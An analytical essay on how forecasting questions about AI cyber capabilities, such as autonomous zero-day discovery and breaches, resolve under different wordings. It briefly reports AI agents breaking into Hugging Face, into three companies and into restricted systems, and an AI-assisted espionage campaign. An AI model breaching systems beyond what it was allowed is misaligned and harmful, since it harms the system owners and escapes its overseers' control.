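The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast in the survey behind the market had been 62%. The score comes from the "unguided" version of the benchmark, in which the AI has to do the whole task without hints about the steps. Some forecasters guessed too low because they were predicting what AI companies would announce as well as what models could do, and they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny.

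The decision whether to count tasks that didn't run could have changed the winning bracket. One trader on Manifold noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have solved 30 tasks, but that three of the 40 hadn't run for technical reasons. That is 81% of the tasks that ran or 75% of the full set, and both scores fall in the market's bracket of 75% to 85%. With 29 tasks solved, the scores would have been 78% and 72.5%, and only the first would have fallen in that bracket.

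Manifold's *400-point pwn solved by an LLM by 2025* requires a language model to do "the bulk of the intellectual work". In a "pwn" task, contestants write an exploit, and 400 points marks the hardest kind. The model may use debuggers and other conventional tools, but a person may not supply most of the insight "via careful prompting". The market stood at 47% in September 2025.

Under this rule, AISLE's test on the OpenBSD bug would probably fail, since the prompt hinted at the crucial arithmetic. The Linux kernel exploit by Bajaj and colleagues is harder to judge, because the agent may have done most of the work, measured in hours, while a human expert supplied an idea it needed.

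The operators of GTG-1002 gave approvals and checked results. Approving an attack doesn't contribute an idea to it, so those approvals wouldn't matter under the pwn rule, but Mayoral-Vilches would lower the system's level because of them. A question writer who wants to rule out only human ideas should say so, because "without human intervention" also rules out repeated human approvals.

### Six events against three questions

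The verdicts below follow the CVE market as its creator clarified it in February 2026.

| Event | New vulnerability with a CVE | State attack on infrastructure | Unintended breach of a restricted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 finds a flaw in the Linux kernel, 2025 | Unclear: "not just assisted a human" | No: there was no attack | No: o3 entered no system |
| Big Sleep finds CVE-2025-6965, 2025 | Unclear: "novel", since attackers knew of it | No: the defenders used the AI | No: Big Sleep entered no restricted system |
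| GTG-1002, 2025 | No: Anthropic named no CVE | No: "purely espionage" | No: the hackers ordered the break-ins |
| Mythos Preview finds and exploits the FreeBSD flaw, 2026 | Yes: "through own analysis" | No: there was no attack | No: Anthropic asked for the exploit |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 2026 | Unclear: needs a CVE for a flaw the agents found | No: no state was behind it | Unclear: needs an official body to call it serious |
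| Anthropic's models break into three companies, 2026 | No: weak passwords and other basic techniques | No: no state was behind it | Unclear: whether the task was an explicit instruction |

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest case of autonomy in the table, yet it doesn't clearly resolve Yes under any of the three questions. The only Yes is for a search that Anthropic's staff requested, on a program they had chosen. None of the questions was meant to rank events by autonomy, so this isn't a flaw in them, but someone who read only the outcomes would get the order wrong.

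The answer to the CVE question for the Hugging Face attack could change without any new event. The attack would also count as a discovery if one of the previously unknown flaws the agents exploited has a CVE number and a public account of how the agents found it.

How the o3 case resolves depends on how one views Heelan's role. He chose the code and sorted the reports, but the model did the reasoning that found the flaw, so "just assisted a human" seems to understate its part. It is less clear whether o3 was an "agent", because it had no tools.

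### Five dates for the same milestone

"AI finds real zero-days" became true sometime between 2024 and 2026, depending on the definition. Most of the dates below come from Lbath and colleagues, who date each level of autonomy by the first source that documents both the level and how often the results were correct, so the underlying work may be older.

| Definition | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
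| A system that includes language models finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, and nobody can intervene while it runs | August 2024 | Team Atlanta's SQLite bug |
| A language-model agent plans the search, and its finds receive CVE numbers | October 2024 | Vulnhuntr |
| An agent works on a given target without human intervention, and most of its reports are correct | June or August 2025 | XBOW in June, an agent for Android apps in August |
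| AI systems discover, validate and patch real vulnerabilities without human intervention | October 2025 | The earlier finds, plus fixes that maintainers accepted |
| An agent also chooses its own targets | July 2026 | OpenAI's agents |

The first and last dates are 23 months apart. A forecaster who predicted in early 2024 that AI would find real zero-days "within a year" was right under the first two definitions and wrong under the other three.

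The third definition has two dates because there is a dispute over XBOW's staff review and the evidence came from XBOW itself. Without that case, Lbath and colleagues move the date to August 2025, when a system that searches Android apps had 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed. The dispute over XBOW therefore changes the date by only two months, despite the attention it received.

The October 2025 date is based on patches from AI agents. By then Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Maintainers had also merged a fix that an agent from the company depthfirst wrote for Netty, a networking library, and some fixes that another agent, PortGPT, had adapted for the Linux kernel.

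Lbath and colleagues rate each task separately, so this date doesn't mean that one system did everything. A question that required a single system to find and patch the same real bug might have resolved yes in August 2024, when Atlantis wrote a patch for the SQLite bug it had found. Atlantis wouldn't count if the question also required maintainers to accept the AI's patch, because SQLite's developers used their own.

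The date moves again if the AI must also check its own patches. It is October 2025 if one accepts Google's and AISLE's reports that their systems did this, and September 2026 if one accepts only evidence that outsiders can check. By then OpenAI had published results from its Defense Factory, a patching service for partners that had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes.

If the forecast question requires expert accuracy in code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years, it resolves in May 2026, by which time independent firms had confirmed most of the Mythos Preview findings they checked. If it instead requires a model that anyone can download, it resolves in April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed flaws found by an agent running on Kimi K2.5. If it requires both a downloadable model and expert accuracy, but allows any code, it resolves in October 2026, when 94.5% of the reports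 from an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro turned out to be true.

### What a question has to state

Vague words can make forecasts hard to interpret even when everyone agrees on the outcome. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* concerned an attack that used language models "in some important way" before 30 September 2024. The community forecast was 35%, and the question resolved No. Metaculus' *Will a new zero day vulnerability be exploited* lists a nearly identical question with a deadline three months later, at 10%. Any attack that met the first deadline would also have met the second, so the later deadline should have had the higher probability. The forecasts may date from different months or come from different people, but forecasters could also have interpreted "major" and "important" differently.

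Some question writers rely on a company's own rating instead of defining terms themselves. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* resolved Yes because OpenAI had rated a model's cyber risk as Medium or higher. Anyone can check that within minutes, but the company decides what Medium means and can change its categories. The survey that Epoch AI analysed had a similar question about persuasion, which went unresolved because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

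Other questions leave the decision to expert opinion. Manifold's *Stephen Casper*, named after an AI safety researcher, is a market on whether a system with "comparable cyber capabilities" to Mythos will be widely available by the end of 2026. In unclear cases, it resolves according to a consensus of researchers or reports from bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute. An AI wrote the criteria, apparently with little information about Mythos, which it describes as a "capability-demonstration project or system". The market stood at 90% in June.

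It is hard to decide whether GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is comparable to Mythos Preview, partly because there is no agreed margin for "comparable". Lbath and colleagues cite a US government assessment published by NIST that puts GLM 5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. The model came out four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners, which would make the two roughly equal. But open models tend to trail closed ones by about eight months on 12 security benchmarks, and the market also covers offensive operations, which are harder to compare than exploit-writing.

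Organisers can also ask forecasters to predict how a panel of experts will judge the outcome. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, pointed out that people who expect 55% of a panel to choose a scenario don't necessarily give it a 55% probability, since they might be almost certain that a narrow majority will choose it. The institute changed the wording of its report in response.

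A question writer who wants to settle most of the disputes in advance could use terms like these:

- People may choose the program and write the instructions. After that, nobody may send the system anything until it delivers its reports. Reviewers may discard reports but not repair them.
- Any harness qualifies if its developers have used it unchanged on at least ten programs.
- The flaw is in a released version of the program, and the maintainers didn't know of it. It doesn't matter whether anyone else did.
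- The maintainers confirm the flaw, and its CVE record gives a severity score of at least 7.
- The developers publish a complete log and the number of false reports, and most reports from the run are correct.
- The discovery happens between two stated dates, and a named judge decides by a third.

The third condition has become more important because several people now often find the same flaw at about the same time. Lbath and colleagues write that three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026, and that somebody tried to exploit it before the agreed disclosure date. Linux maintainers now ask anyone who finds a bug with a language model's help to treat it as already public. A question that requires a flaw to be unknown to everyone would soon be impossible to resolve.

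The phrase "a released version of the program" also needs careful interpretation. In an experiment Anthropic described, agents searched 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known flaws. They found two zero-days and wrote exploits worth $3,694, at a cost of $3,476 for the GPT-5 run. The experiment should count as a discovery in real software, because the contracts were real and the flaws were new, but not as an intrusion, because the theft took place in a simulation.

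The drawback of strict terms is that none of the six events in the table would clearly meet all of them, mainly because hardly anybody publishes complete logs. Heelan came closest to disclosing enough, but most of o3's reports were false. A No would therefore mean that nobody had proved an autonomous discovery to this standard, not that none had happened. Like the original CVE market, the question would partly measure how people write up their results.

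Each extra condition also lowers the probability and makes the forecast harder to interpret. If a question has six conditions, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of meeting all six is only 26%. Manifold's *Will GPT-5.3-Codex (or successor) independently fix a critical security vulnerability* stood at 10% in February 2026. The model had to find, fix and validate a critical flaw in its own code or training systems by July, with no human help. Since AI systems had been patching other people's software without help since October 2025, traders probably doubted that the other conditions, such as the choice of target, would be met, though the price alone can't confirm that.

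A better approach is to ask the question twice and leave the disputed clause out of one version. On the Metaculus list, for example, a question about attacks that used language models in an important way stood at 10%, and the same question limited to "autonomously self-replicating" models stood at 1%. If the same people made both forecasts at the same time, the gap measures how much that phrase mattered to them. For autonomous discovery, the two versions could differ in whether staff may review the reports. However, each version gets fewer forecasters, and Manifold's market on restricted systems seems to have attracted only three traders even without a second version.
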